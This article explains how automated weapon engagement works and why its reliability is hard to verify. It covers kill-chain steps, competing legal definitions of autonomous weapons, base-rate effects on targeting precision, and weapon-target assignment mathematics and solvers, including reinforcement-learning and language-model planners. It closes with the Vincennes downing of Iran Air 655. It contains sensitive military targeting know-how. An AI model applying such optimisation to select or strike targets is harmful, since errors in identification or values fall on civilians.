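# Automated engagement decisions in weapons: how they are optimised, how they are tested, and why their reliability is hard to verify

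## What an autonomous engagement decision consists of

An engagement is the use of a weapon against a particular target, from the decision to attack to the effect. Armed forces now use software for large parts of this process, such as picking out possible targets in camera and radar data, ranking them, matching them to weapons and steering munitions through the last seconds of flight. A few weapons complete the whole sequence with nobody involved after launch. Israel's Harpy, a drone that searches for radar transmitters and destroys them, has been able to do this since the early 1990s, as Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* points out. Software that learns to recognise targets from examples, instead of following rules a programmer wrote, is newer. Deciding whether it is reliable enough to trust with a weapon is partly a matter of testing,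 but first requires establishing exactly what the machine decides.

### The steps of an engagement

Soldiers call the sequence the "kill chain" and divide it in various ways. Nine steps cover most versions.

| Step | Question it settles |
| --- | --- |
| Detect | Is something there? |
| Track | Where is it going, and is it the same object as a moment ago? |
| Classify | What kind of thing is it? |
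| Identify | Whose is it, or which one is it? |
| Decide whether to attack | Should anyone use force against it? |
| Assign a weapon | Which of the weapons within reach? |
| Fire | At what moment? |
| Assess | Did the attack have the intended effect? |
| Abort | Has something changed that should stop it? |

The steps don't follow a strict order, since tracking continues until impact and an abort can come at any point before it. Classification and identification can fail separately, though they are easily confused. Russia and Ukraine both field the T-72 tank, so a program can classify a T-72 correctly and still fail to identify which side it belongs to. Mistakes in one step also carry into later ones. If each of the first four steps is right 95% of the time, and the errors are independent, all four are right only about 81% of the time.

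Machines already perform most of the steps in an engagement. *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), the U.S. Department of Defense directive that sets American policy on these weapons, lists what software may do in a weapon still classed as semi-autonomous: acquire, track and identify potential targets, point them out to an operator, prioritise the ones the operator has selected, time the shot, and guide the munition to the target. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) describes Palantir's MetaConstellation, a platform that merges satellite, radar and other data and uses image-recognition models to detect and track vehicles (much of the public account of it comes from Palantir). Software can also guide the final attack. Early versions of the Switchblade 600, a small munition that circles before it strikes, needed a pilot for most of the flight but could pursue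 a selected target after the data link failed. The department requires that a weapon unable to finish an engagement within the intended time and area either terminate it or refer back to the operator.

The remaining decision is whether to attack. In June 2026 a Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI does not "autonomously select or strike targets" (*Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*). This describes American practice rather than what machines can do, since Harpy does both.

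### Where autonomy begins

According to *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026), the most cited definition of an autonomous weapon system is the U.S. Department of Defense's. It covers any weapon that, once activated, can "select and engage targets" without further input from an operator, even if an operator can watch and override it. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets, or "specific target groups", that an operator has selected. A specific target group could be a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not all tanks of a certain model.

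Whether a weapon counts as autonomous depends mostly on whether a human or the machine selects the target. The lawyer Aurel Sari, in the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026), calls selection without human intervention the core of the definition of an autonomous weapon. But it is hard to identify which step counts as selection in a real weapon, such as a missile.

An anti-radiation missile, which homes on a radar's transmissions, may switch on its seeker and find the radar only after launch. The US Department of Defense classes such lock-on-after-launch munitions as semi-autonomous if crews rely on procedures that maximise the probability that only the selected targets are inside the seeker's search area. Lundgren and Wood (2026) start from the same definition in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, but conclude that anti-radiation missiles are autonomous weapons, as are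 missile interceptors and even landmines. Until recently, the British Ministry of Defence reserved "autonomous" for systems "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction", which excluded all such missiles. Lundgren and Wood fairly complain that this demanding definition mainly allowed the government to declare that it had no autonomous weapons.

Under the American treatment, the missile's category depends on how likely it is that another radar is transmitting in the search area. That likelihood depends as much on where and when the missile is fired as on the missile itself. The department gives no figure for the likelihood at which the category changes.

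At the United Nations, a Group of Governmental Experts has worked on lethal autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. In March 2026 international forums still used no agreed definition of these weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). On 4 September the group adopted a report by consensus, its chair later told a preparatory committee (United Nations, 2026). The report's working characterisation is roughly a system that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention by the person operating it.

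Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*, a civil-society newsletter on the talks, lists the word "identifying" among the most debated issues of the September 2025 session, where the chair's text had only "select and engage". If a weapon must perform all three functions to be covered, adding a function can only narrow the range of weapons included. By December, the expert group's *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text* (2025) had all three, along with a clause under which a system is not excluded merely because an operator set the parameters of its targets.

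Before adoption, the chair read into the record two understandings that matter more than the wording. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, he said that the characterisation depends on what a system is capable of doing, and that the group had considered but not adopted proposals based on a system's design purpose or primary function. He also said that a "specific group of targets" means one that the people planning or carrying out the attack have determined themselves. If they specify only a category and the system selects which objects in it to attack, the system still falls within the characterisation.

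The Altius 600 and 700, drones made by the American defence company Anduril, can recognise and track targets and coordinate with one another. Anduril has marketed the Altius as having an "operator on the loop", but its chief executive said in a 2023 interview that once the drone has found a potential target, an operator makes the final call to engage or abort. Just Security concludes that the Altius could be an autonomous weapon but reportedly operates as a semi-autonomous one because of its design and standing procedure. By the chair's test of capability, the drone is probably an autonomous weapon whatever the procedure, at least if its software can attack without the operator's consent, and outsiders have only the company's word on whether it can.

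Even a careful definition can be hard to apply when the targets move after launch. Just Security describes a brigade that launches a drone swarm at a particular tank formation, spotted 20 minutes earlier. When the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered for cover. Neither the American definition nor the chair's gloss makes clear whether the commander has selected each tank that the swarm now hunts down, or only a formation that no longer exists.

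*Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that all of these definitions are applied to the wrong object. It treats the software that fuses sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right, whatever munition delivers the force. The White House ordered an update of the American directive in June 2026, so the official position may change.

### In the loop and on the loop

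Much of the debate uses simpler terms. A human is "in the loop" if a person must approve each attack, and "on the loop" if the system starts attacks while a person watches and can stop them. Just Security matches the first roughly to the Pentagon's semi-autonomous weapons and the second to its "operator-supervised" autonomous ones. American targeting doctrine, revised in April 2026, makes the same distinction. Bloomberg, whose reporters saw the unpublished text, quotes it as contrasting systems "in which a human initiates actions" with "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring".

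A weapon with a person in the loop attacks only if that person approves, whereas one with a person on the loop attacks unless that person stops it. A supervisor on the loop therefore has limited time to act. The U.S. Department of Defense describes an operator-supervised weapon as one whose operator can intervene "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". If the weapon takes four seconds from detection to impact and the operator needs ten to understand the screen, the operator is nominally on the loop but cannot intervene in time. Requiring approval may also provide little control if the person approving has no independent way to check what the machine proposes.

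American policy requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a human in the loop, as many people assume. American diplomats told the United Nations in 2016 that the wording was deliberately flexible because the right level changes with the setting. Hepworth and colleagues note that the UN group has similarly replaced "meaningful human control", long favoured by campaigners, with "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Such flexible wording may be sensible policy, but it doesn't give engineers a criterion they can test a system against.

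### What the law asks of an attacker

The law of armed conflict has three main requirements, set out in most detail in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions (1977). The United States has not ratified the Protocol but accepts its basic rules. Distinction means directing attacks only at fighters and military objectives, and not at civilians, who lose their protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage that the attacker anticipates. Precautions include doing everything feasible to check that the target is lawful, choosing means that spare civilians, and calling off the attack if the facts turn out to be different. A buyer can express some of these requirements as numbers, such as a maximum error rate for recognising a certain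 tank, the limits of the area a system must stay inside, and the time after which it must stop searching. "Excessive" cannot be expressed this way, because there is no common unit for harm to people and a military advantage that depends on a commander's plan. Distinction cannot be fully expressed in numbers either, because a school becomes a military objective when troops fire from its roof and may cease to be one when they leave, even though the building has not changed.

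This may be part of the appeal of a proposal from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) that states prohibit autonomous weapons that target people and restrict the rest to objects that are military by nature. A tank or a warship is a military objective almost regardless of circumstances, so for such objects a measured recognition rate comes closest to settling the legal question. It does not fully settle it, because attacking a tank beside a crowded clinic still raises a proportionality problem.

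### False alarms and the base rate

The basic data for the measurable part are counts of false alarms, where something is treated as a target when it is not one, and misses, where a real target is not recognised. For a given recognition program, requiring more evidence before declaring a target reduces false alarms but increases misses. The U.S. Department of Defense openly accepts this trade-off. It wants to reduce unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while the mission still succeeds, and says that this does not mean the lowest possible risk, which a weapon could achieve by never attacking.

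A commander cannot work out from error rates alone how often the system is right when it declares an object a target. This proportion, called precision, also depends heavily on the base rate, the share of real targets among all the objects the system examines. Suppose a system examines 10,000 objects, of which 100 are real targets. It finds 95% of the targets and wrongly flags 2% of the other objects.

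| | Real targets | Other objects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged as a target | 95 | 198 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 9,702 |

The system has handled about 98% of the objects correctly. But it has made 293 declarations and only 95 of them are right, a precision of about 32%. In general, with base rate *b*, detection rate *d* and false-alarm rate *f*,

precision = *bd* / (*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

Detecting all 100 targets would raise precision only to about 34%. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 2% to 0.1% would reduce wrong declarations from 198 to about 10 and raise precision to about 91%. But that gain also depends on the base rate. If only 10 of the 10,000 objects were real targets, instead of 100, the improved system's precision would be about 49%.

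The base rate depends on where the system operates, and nobody can program it in. On a test range where half of the objects are targets, the original system, with its 2% false-alarm rate, would have a precision of about 98%. In the field, the same software with the same error rates would be wrong in two out of three of its target identifications. A test report that gives precision without the base rate is almost useless for predicting precision in the field.

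The consequences of the 198 wrong declarations depend on who decides whether to attack. With a human in the loop, they are proposals that someone has to catch among 95 correct ones. If no human is in or on the loop, they become attacks until the ammunition runs out. The count also doesn't reflect how much harm each error could cause, since an empty truck and a full bus each count as one wrong declaration.

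### Two meanings of verification

To an engineer, verification means showing by evidence that a system meets a stated requirement, for instance a false-alarm rate below 0.1% in specified conditions. The Department of Defense uses the word in this sense when it demands verification and testing before it fields a weapon. Arms-control diplomats mean something else: showing other states that a country keeps to an agreed limit on weapons. *United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence* has the word in that sense, in a passage about confidence that states adhere to their commitments. The usual way to avoid confusion is to call this treaty verification. (Lawyers add a use of their own, the attacker's duty to verify a target before striking it, which is the subject of a working paper by Sari (2026).)

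The two tasks need different evidence. An engineer who works for the buyer can in principle examine the code, training data and test records, but a foreign inspector usually cannot, and some governments intend to keep it that way. According to the United Nations transcript, Turkey stated for the record at the UN group's final session that nothing in the report should require sharing source code or training data. Without such access, inspectors can examine only the hardware and the aftermath of an attack. A 2021 UN report described the use of the Kargu-2, a Turkish attack drone, against convoys and retreating fighters in Libya without a data link between operator and munition. Some analysts took this to mean that the drone had acted autonomously. Its manufacturer, STM, disputes that and says that a human operator is meant to carry out the drone's strike missions in full.

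## Assigning weapons to targets: the mathematics since 1958

Operations research, the study of how to use limited resources to best effect, grew out of military planning in the Second World War. In the 1950s, mathematicians in the field began to treat one step of an engagement, the assignment of weapons to targets, as an optimisation problem. Manne (1958), in *A Target-Assignment Problem*, compared the task to the "personnel-assignment" problem, in which a manager matches people to jobs to maximise their total output. With weapons, however, a second missile fired at the same target is worth less than the first, because the first may already have destroyed it, so the total is not a simple sum of separate matches. Manne showed that linear programming, a standard method for problems that are simple sums, would ordinarily still come close to the best answer.

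The calculation starts from a list of targets that a person or machine has already detected, classified and identified. It determines which of them to attack and with which weapons. If it assigns no weapon to a target, that target is not attacked, so assigning weapons is also part of deciding whether to attack.

### The formula and an example

Ahuja, Kumar and colleagues (2003), in *Exact and Heuristic Algorithms for the Weapon Target Assignment Problem*, give the form that has become standard. The planner chooses whole numbers *x*ᵢⱼ, none of them negative, so as to

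minimise Σⱼ *V*ⱼ ∏ᵢ (1 − *p*ᵢⱼ)^*x*ᵢⱼ

subject to Σⱼ *x*ᵢⱼ ≤ *W*ᵢ for every weapon type *i*.

Here *j* runs over the targets and *i* over the types of weapon. *V*ⱼ is the value of target *j*, which someone has to choose. *p*ᵢⱼ is the probability that one weapon of type *i* destroys target *j*, and *x*ᵢⱼ is the number of weapons of that type that the planner sends against it. The target survives one such shot with probability 1 − *p*ᵢⱼ, and raising this to the power *x*ᵢⱼ gives the probability that it survives all of them. ∏ multiplies these probabilities across the types of weapon. Multiplying the result by *V*ⱼ gives the target's expected surviving value, and Σ adds this up over all targets. The second line limits the total number of weapons of type *i* that can be fired to the stock *W*ᵢ.

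For an attacker, *V*ⱼ is the value of destroying an enemy target. In air defence, it is the damage an incoming missile would do if it got through, and the sum is the expected damage.

Suppose a ship has three identical interceptors and faces two incoming missiles. The first missile would do 10 units of damage and the second 6, and each interceptor has a 0.7 chance of stopping the missile it is fired at. If two interceptors are fired at the first missile, both fail with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, which leaves an expected damage of 0.9. The remaining interceptor fails against the second missile with probability 0.3, which leaves an expected damage of 1.8, for a total of 2.7.

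| Interceptors sent at the first and second missile | Expected damage if *p* = 0.7 | Expected damage if *p* = 0.4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3–0 | 6.27 | 8.16 |
| 2–1 | 2.70 | 7.20 |
| 1–2 | 3.54 | 8.16 |

The 2–1 split is best. (Sending all three at the second missile is worse than anything in the table.) If the interceptors actually work only 40% of the time, perhaps because the figure of 0.7 came from trials against easier missiles, the expected damage is 7.20, more than two and a half times the planner's estimate. The 2–1 split is still best, and remains so until the true probability falls below about 0.23, so an assignment can look sensible even when the probability behind it is badly wrong.

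Misidentifying a target is worse. Suppose the second track, the radar's record of one moving object, is an airliner that the system has taken for a missile. The formula still gives it a value of 6 and calculates that the single interceptor sent at it removes 4.2 units of expected damage. That interceptor actually has a 70% chance of shooting down the airliner, and a better interceptor would have a higher chance. The right choice is 3–0, which leaves 0.27 units of expected missile damage and doesn't endanger the airliner, but the formula ranks it last of the three splits in the table.

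### Why the problem is hard

There are four ways to fire all three of a defender's identical interceptors at two missiles, few enough to check by hand. If there are twenty different interceptors, each fired at one of twenty missiles, there are 20²⁰ possible assignments, or about 10²⁶. A computer checking a billion assignments per second would need more than three billion years to check them all.

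A good method doesn't check every assignment, but in 1986 Lloyd and Witsenhausen proved that the problem is NP-complete, which makes it very unlikely that any method is fast in all cases. "Fast" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. The proof concerns the yes-or-no question of whether some assignment keeps the expected surviving value below a given figure. This question belongs to NP, the class of problems for which a proposed solution is quick to check, because checking an assignment takes only some multiplication and addition. A problem in NP is NP-complete if every other problem in the class can be quickly translated into it. A fast method for assigning weapons would therefore also give a fast method for a huge number of problems in scheduling, routing and logic, for which decades of research have produced none. Most computer scientists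 believe that no such method exists.

The NP-completeness result concerns only the hardest cases as problems grow, so a program may still solve a particular case exactly, even a large one. Engineers nonetheless took it as a reason to use heuristics, which are methods that usually find a good answer but don't guarantee the best one. *Algorithm Suite for SDI MidCourse Weapons Allocation* (1987), from the American programme for defence against ballistic missiles, cites NP-completeness as the reason for using them.

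### Ways of solving it

The simplest heuristic, the greedy method, assigns one weapon at a time, always where it reduces the expected damage most. In the ship's case, the first interceptor is worth 7.0 units against the first missile and 4.2 against the second, so it goes to the first. A second shot at the first missile would add only 2.1, so the second interceptor goes to the second missile. The third is worth 2.1 against the first missile and 1.26 against the second, so it goes to the first, which gives the best split of two interceptors to one. With identical weapons and this formula, the greedy method always finds the optimum, because each further shot at a target reduces the expected damage by less than the one before.

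The greedy method can go wrong when the weapons differ. Suppose one interceptor can reach both missiles and stops the first with probability 0.9 and the second with probability 0.8. A second interceptor can reach only the first missile, which it stops with probability 0.8. The greedy method assigns the first interceptor to the first missile, because that gives the largest single reduction in expected damage. The second interceptor can only be assigned to the same missile, so nothing is fired at the second missile and the expected damage is 6.2. Assigning the first interceptor to the second missile instead would have reduced the expected damage to 3.2.

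*Distributed Marginal Return* (Mammadov, Pearce and colleagues, 2026) adapts the greedy idea to a group of armed platforms with no central computer. Each platform knows only its own weapons. It calculates how much one more shot would reduce a target's surviving value and sends that figure to its neighbours as a bid. The network resolves conflicts between bids and accepts several compatible bids at once, because their gains add up. In simulations, the method found better assignments with less communication than two earlier methods, one based on auctions and one on game theory.

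Search heuristics start from one or more complete assignments and try to improve them through many small changes. Genetic algorithms combine parts of good assignments and alter them at random. Simulated annealing sometimes accepts a worse assignment to avoid getting stuck at one that every small change would make worse. Ahuja and colleagues use a search that moves weapons among several targets at once, which can find improvements that no single swap would. They report almost optimal answers for 200 weapons and 200 targets within a few seconds.

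Calling an answer almost optimal requires knowing how far it could be from the best one, which exact methods make possible. Early exact methods dealt with special cases. Ahuja and colleagues credit one of these, an algorithm for identical weapons, to denBroeder and co-workers, who published *On Optimum Target Assignments* (1959) from Lockheed's missile division. For the general problem, according to Ahuja and colleagues, no exact method before theirs could handle even 20 weapons and 20 targets.

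Their approach, branch and bound, sorts the possible assignments into groups and calculates an upper limit on the damage that any assignment in each group can do. If the program has already found an assignment that does more damage than that limit, it discards the whole group without checking each one. They get one of their bounds by assuming that every weapon is as effective against a target as the best weapon available. Another goes back to Manne, who credited the underlying idea to George Dantzig, a founder of linear programming. A target's chance of surviving several shots is the product of its chances of surviving each one. The logarithm of a product is a sum, so each shot adds a fixed amount to a running total for its target. The surviving value falls along a curve as that total grows, and approximating the curve with short straight segments makes the problem linear.

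With these methods they found exact solutions for up to 80 weapons and 80 targets. Andersen, Pavlikov and Toffolo (2022), in *Weapon-target assignment problem*, came within 2% of the optimum for 1,500 weapons and 1,000 targets in two hours. Bertsimas and Paskov (2025), in *Solving Large-Scale Weapon Target Assignment Problems in Seconds Using Branch-Price-And-Cut*, report exact solutions in seconds to problems that used to take hours, and a method that scales to 10,000 weapons and targets on a laptop. Computing power is no longer much of an obstacle for the basic problem, in which everything is known and all weapons are launched at the same time.

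### Looking before shooting again

A defender who has time can fire some weapons, see what they hit and then assign the rest. Researchers call this the dynamic version of the problem, or "shoot-look-shoot". The ship could fire one interceptor at each missile and keep the third for whichever survives, or for the more dangerous one if both do. At a success probability of 0.7, this lowers the expected damage from 2.70 to about 1.82 with the same three interceptors.

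Hosein and Athans give a larger case in *The Dynamic Weapon-Target Assignment Problem*, a 1989 progress report supported by the US Office of Naval Research. They assign values to the defended assets instead of to the missiles. This matters when several missiles are heading for one asset, since stopping all but one may achieve very little. In one example, 100 missiles attack ten equally valuable assets, ten missiles to each, and any missile that gets through destroys its asset. The defender has 200 interceptors, each with a 0.6 chance of success.

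If all the interceptors must be fired at once, the defender does best to abandon five assets and fire four interceptors at each missile heading for the other five, which saves 3.9 assets on average. If the defender can see which missiles survive a first round, it can fire one interceptor at every missile and then use the remaining hundred on those that are left. At least 7.1 assets then survive on average. Hosein and Athans put the benefit of such feedback at "roughly a factor of two".

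Firing in rounds makes the calculation much harder, because the plan for the first round has to account for every way it might turn out. Hosein and Athans simplify the calculation by assuming, among other things, that the chance of stopping a missile depends only on the asset it is heading for. They also assume that the defender sees the results of the first round correctly. If the radar reports a surviving missile as destroyed, the defender won't fire at it in the second round.

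### Learned solvers

Several recent papers replace the hand-written method with a neural network trained by reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error to raise a numerical score. Training takes a long time, but the trained network can respond to a new situation almost at once. In *Artificial Intelligence in Combat Decision-making*, Oh, Byueon and colleagues argue for the change because earlier methods used oversimplified models, required heavy computation and had to recalculate whenever the size of the problem changed.

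*Reinforcement Learning for Decision-Level Interception Prioritization in Drone Swarm Defense* (Palmas, 2025) describes the most fully documented test. In each simulated attack, 50 explosive drones fly at an area about 200 metres across containing three protected zones, worth 2, 5 and 10 points. Four fixed weapons defend the area, and the software repeatedly chooses which drone each should engage. The software loses points whenever a drone hits a zone, in proportion to the drone's explosive power and the zone's value. Over 500 attacks, average damage was 40.7% with the learned policy and 52.1% with a hand-written rule.

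That is a real improvement over the rule, but the rule looks like a weak baseline. As Palmas prints it, a drone's priority depends on the sum of its distances to the three zones, each divided by the zone's value and radius. The division makes the distance to the least valuable zone count ten times as much as the distance to the most valuable one, which is presumably the opposite of what was intended. The only other comparison was with random choice, so the experiment doesn't show how the learned policy compares with a good conventional solver. The scenario also favours the defender. The simulated sensors make mistakes about the drones' size and explosive power, but everything in the air is hostile, and the attackers never react to the defence.

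Other scenarios have similar limits. Merkulov, Iceland and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement-Learning-Based Cooperative Dynamic Weapon-Target Assignment in a Multiagent Engagement*, send two waves of interceptors against targets whose movements are fixed in advance. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Optimization of Multi-Platform Dynamic Weapon-Target Assignment Based on Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, use their own models of threat and damage to train several weapon platforms to reduce the expected threat with few weapons. *Reinforcement Learning-Based Method for Collaborative Target Assignment Against Heterogeneous UAV Swarms* (2026) claims good generalisation and robustness against mixed drone swarms, based on experiments with an air-defence problem designed for the study.

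According to *A transformer-based reinforcement learning approach for scalable weapon target assignment* (2025), its model outperforms "selected exact and heuristic algorithms". An exact method that runs to completion finds the best possible assignment. A learned model can therefore outperform an exact method only by finding an equally good assignment sooner, or by finding a better one when the exact method runs out of time.

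*Generalized Intelligence for Tactical Decision-Making* (Autenrieb and Ostermann, 2025), from the German Aerospace Center, used a general-purpose language model, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, to assign interceptors to targets. In a two-dimensional simulation, ten interceptors defended three sites against ten targets that didn't manoeuvre. The model received distances, closing speeds, threat levels and priorities as text, and returned a list of assignments within one or two seconds. The interceptors hit all ten targets, and the conventional methods did about as well.

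The test could hardly have distinguished a good planner from a bad one. In the procedure that Autenrieb and Ostermann print, the first assignment comes from the Hungarian algorithm, an exact method from 1955 for one-to-one matching, though their text also allows a random start. The model then has instructions to keep the previous assignment unless a change is clearly advantageous. After a Hungarian start, a program that copied its input would probably have done well too. Autenrieb and Ostermann leave thorough benchmarking for later.

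None of these papers reports evidence from the field. Palmas lists field validation as future work and presents the software as an aid to human operators, who would approve or change its recommendations. The American naval thesis *Heterogeneous Defensive Naval Weapon Assignment to Swarming Threats* claims only that its ship defence tool, though conventional, "has the potential" to give operators recommendations in real time.

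### Errors inherited from the inputs

The quality of an optimal assignment depends on the accuracy of the values, probabilities and identities used to compute it. The solvers above either take these inputs as given or learn in a simulator that has them built in, so a faster or more sophisticated solver does not correct errors in them.

The values are judgments written as numbers, and anything without a number doesn't affect the result. The algorithm by Mammadov and colleagues minimises the surviving value of the targets plus the cost of the weapons used, although they write that advanced assignment algorithms minimise collateral damage. Their algorithm doesn't count harm to bystanders, so an attack on a tank beside a crowded clinic scores the same as an attack on that tank in an empty field.

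The probabilities can matter more than they did in the ship's case, where a wrong figure left the best split unchanged. Hosein and Athans found that the outcome of their static problem is very sensitive to the success probability when that probability exceeds 0.5. By their formula, a planner who believes that each interceptor works 80% of the time should defend all ten assets, with two interceptors for each missile, and expect about 6.6 assets to survive. If the true figure is 60%, only about 1.7 will survive, whereas the plan that abandons half the assets would have saved 3.9.

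Multiplying the failure probabilities of separate shots is correct only if the shots fail independently, an assumption that Hosein and Athans state explicitly. If the two interceptors sent at the ship's first missile share a software fault, so that they either both work or both fail, the chance that the missile gets through is 30% instead of 9%, and the expected damage under the 2–1 split rises from 2.70 to 4.80. Engineers call this a common-mode failure, in which the same fault affects many units at once because they share software or data. Shared data can cause such a failure even when the weapons themselves work correctly. In the scheme of Mammadov and colleagues, the platforms do not share the details of their weapons, but they all use the same target numbers and values. If an airliner is listed as a missile in that shared data, every platform in range may bid to shoot it down.

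Earlier steps in the engagement identify each track, now often with the help of learned image recognition. A designer could give airliners a large negative value, so that destroying one counts as a loss, but this helps only if the system knows which track is the airliner. If it isn't sure, it could weight the two possibilities by their probabilities. Suppose someone sets the loss of an airliner at 1,000 on the scale where the ship's second missile counts as 6. If there is a 1% chance that the track is an airliner, its expected value is 0.99 × 6 − 0.01 × 1,000, or about −4, and the best split is 3–0. If the chance is 0.5%, the value is about +1 and the best split is 2–1 again. Whether the ship fires at the track would then depend on telling a 1% chance of mistaken identity from a 0.5% chance, and on the value someone gives an airliner full of people relative to damage to a ship.

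## Automatic air defence and its accidents, from the 1970s

Air defence was the first field in which armed forces let software handle most of an engagement. In the 1970s American engineers developed three systems that are still discussed in most arguments about autonomous weapons. Phalanx is a rapid-fire gun with its own radar, used as a warship's last defence against missiles. Aegis connects a warship's main radar, its computers and its longer-range missiles. Patriot does a similar job on land. All three follow rules that programmers and crews wrote by hand, rather than behaviour learned from examples. The rules label each radar track as, for example, friend, unknown or hostile.

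### How the rules work

A radar measures an object's position, altitude, speed and heading, and a classification rule compares those figures with fixed limits. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) lists some of the rules in use on the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes in the Persian Gulf that July. One labelled an unidentified track "assumed enemy" if it was more than 30 miles away, above 55,000 feet and flying at between 1,150 and 2,200 knots (nautical miles per hour). Apart from Concorde, no airliner in service came near those figures. Other rules alerted the crew when an inbound track reached a certain distance, or made the system ask once a minute for tracks to identify themselves.

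Identification friend or foe (IFF) works by radio. A ship or ground station sends a signal, and a transponder on the aircraft answers with a code. IFF has several modes. Any aircraft, including an airliner, can answer in Mode III. Modes I and II are military, and Mode IV is encrypted so that an enemy can't easily fake a reply. A correct Mode IV reply is good evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but getting no reply is much weaker evidence that it is hostile, since the transponder may be broken or the aircraft may be a civilian one with no military modes.

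The crew's settings determine what the system does once a track has a label. In automatic mode, Phalanx searches for tracks that fit its criteria for an incoming missile and fires at them without human approval. Crews can also set it to do everything except fire. The one working Phalanx on Vincennes was in its automatic air-defence mode with "hold fire" on. Aegis crews can write rules that only label tracks, or rules that also launch missiles. Patriot can propose a launch to its operator or, against missiles, launch unless the operator stops it. The same battery can therefore switch between having a human in the loop and having one on the loop without any change to its hardware.

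There are good reasons to automate air defence. A missile flying at 600 knots covers ten nautical miles in a minute, and several may arrive together. Threats are also recognisable, since nothing civilian follows the path of a ballistic missile or flies just above the waves towards a warship at that speed. There are few civilian objects nearby on the open ocean, and an incoming missile has nobody on board.

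These advantages shrink when the track could be an aircraft, and near an airport they largely disappear. The investigators of the Vincennes incident collected typical speeds for the Iranian F-14 fighter and the Airbus A300 airliner:

| Aircraft and activity | Speed in knots |
| --- | --- |
| F-14, climbing to its patrol station | 250 |
| F-14, on patrol | 350–400 |
| F-14, intercepting another aircraft | 500–550 |
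| A300, climbing | 350–370 |
| A300, cruising | 450–460 |

An A300 climbing away from an Iranian airport and an F-14 on patrol cannot be told apart by speed alone. Altitude does not distinguish them either, unless the aircraft is very high. The investigators concluded that the Navy's tools for telling friendly from hostile aircraft were designed mainly for the open ocean, and that its weapons "can reach further and often react more quickly than sensors can evaluate".

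### Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988 an Iran Air A300 left Bandar Abbas for Dubai 27 minutes late. Civilian airlines share the airport with the Iranian air force. The cruiser Vincennes was 47 miles away, in a gun battle with Iranian small boats. About seven minutes after takeoff, the cruiser shot the airliner down with two missiles, killing all 290 people on board.

Aegis records its radar data and most of the buttons its operators press, so Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the investigation, could compare the tapes with what the crew remembered.

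| | The ship's recorded data | What the crew reported or recalled |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Altitude | Climbing throughout, 12,950 feet at launch | Descending, about 7,800 feet |
| Speed | Rising gradually to 385 knots | Rising, 445 knots |
| IFF reply | Mode III, code 6760 | Mode II, code 1100, and Mode III, code 6675 |
| Course | Inside its 20-mile-wide airway, about 3 miles off the centre line | Off the usual route, veering to attack |

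The Mode II code first misled the crew, because the ship's intelligence linked it to Iranian F-14s. The Airbus could not have sent it, since Airbus never delivered an A300 with Mode II equipment. According to Fogarty's reconstruction, the operator responsible for identification had selected the aircraft while it was taking off. The symbol on his screen then moved with the plane, but he had to adjust the separate device that read IFF replies by hand, and he left it set to the original distance for almost 90 seconds. Atmospheric conditions were carrying radio signals unusually far that day, and the device probably picked up a military aircraft parked at Bandar Abbas.

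The reports of a descent are harder to explain. A petty officer began giving them when the airliner was 12 to 15 miles away, and by the end he was shouting. The officer who passed them on to the captain, Will Rogers, had a readout that showed the plane climbing, but didn't check it. Fogarty thought the petty officer might have confused the figures for distance and altitude. Navy medical experts suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which people who expect an attack unconsciously distort the evidence to fit. The plane did pass through the reported altitude of 7,800 feet, but 33 seconds after the missile struck, as it fell into the sea.

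The tapes also show that Aegis changed the airliner's track number from 4474 to 4131 early in the flight, after another American ship had reported the same aircraft under the second number. The old number then reappeared on the shared network, attached to a friendly aircraft about 110 miles away. Roughly two minutes before the launch, an operator on Vincennes called up that track for five seconds. By coincidence, the friendly aircraft was flying at 448 knots, close to the 445 that the crew later reported for the airliner. Fogarty ruled out a mix-up in the data link, but anyone who looked up the old number would have seen the wrong aircraft even with the link working properly.

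Fogarty estimated that Rogers had about three minutes and 40 seconds between first hearing of a possible threat and making his decision. General George Crist, who reviewed the findings as head of Central Command, put it at about four minutes, with less than one in which to decide. Rogers had announced that he would fire at 20 miles, but held off. When an officer called out that the contact might be a commercial aircraft, Rogers raised a hand to show that he had heard. The airliner's failure to answer repeated radio warnings counted against it, although the pilot was probably talking to air traffic control and not listening to the distress frequency.

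The launch itself was manual. Rogers turned a firing key, and if anything the software delayed the shot. One operator pressed the button to request a guidance radar more than twenty times while an inexperienced officer repeatedly pressed the wrong keys to authorise the shot. Fogarty wrote that Aegis had worked as designed, and that Rogers "might not have engaged" if he had relied on its data alone. The title of Time's *Blaming men not machines* summarises the common reading of the findings.

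Evidence from another ship gives that reading some support. The frigate USS Sides was tracking the same airliner from about 18 miles away, and the ship's captain judged the plane no threat. Two of his crew recognised it as a commercial flight, although he may never have heard them. But Sides wasn't in a gun battle, and the airliner wasn't flying towards it.

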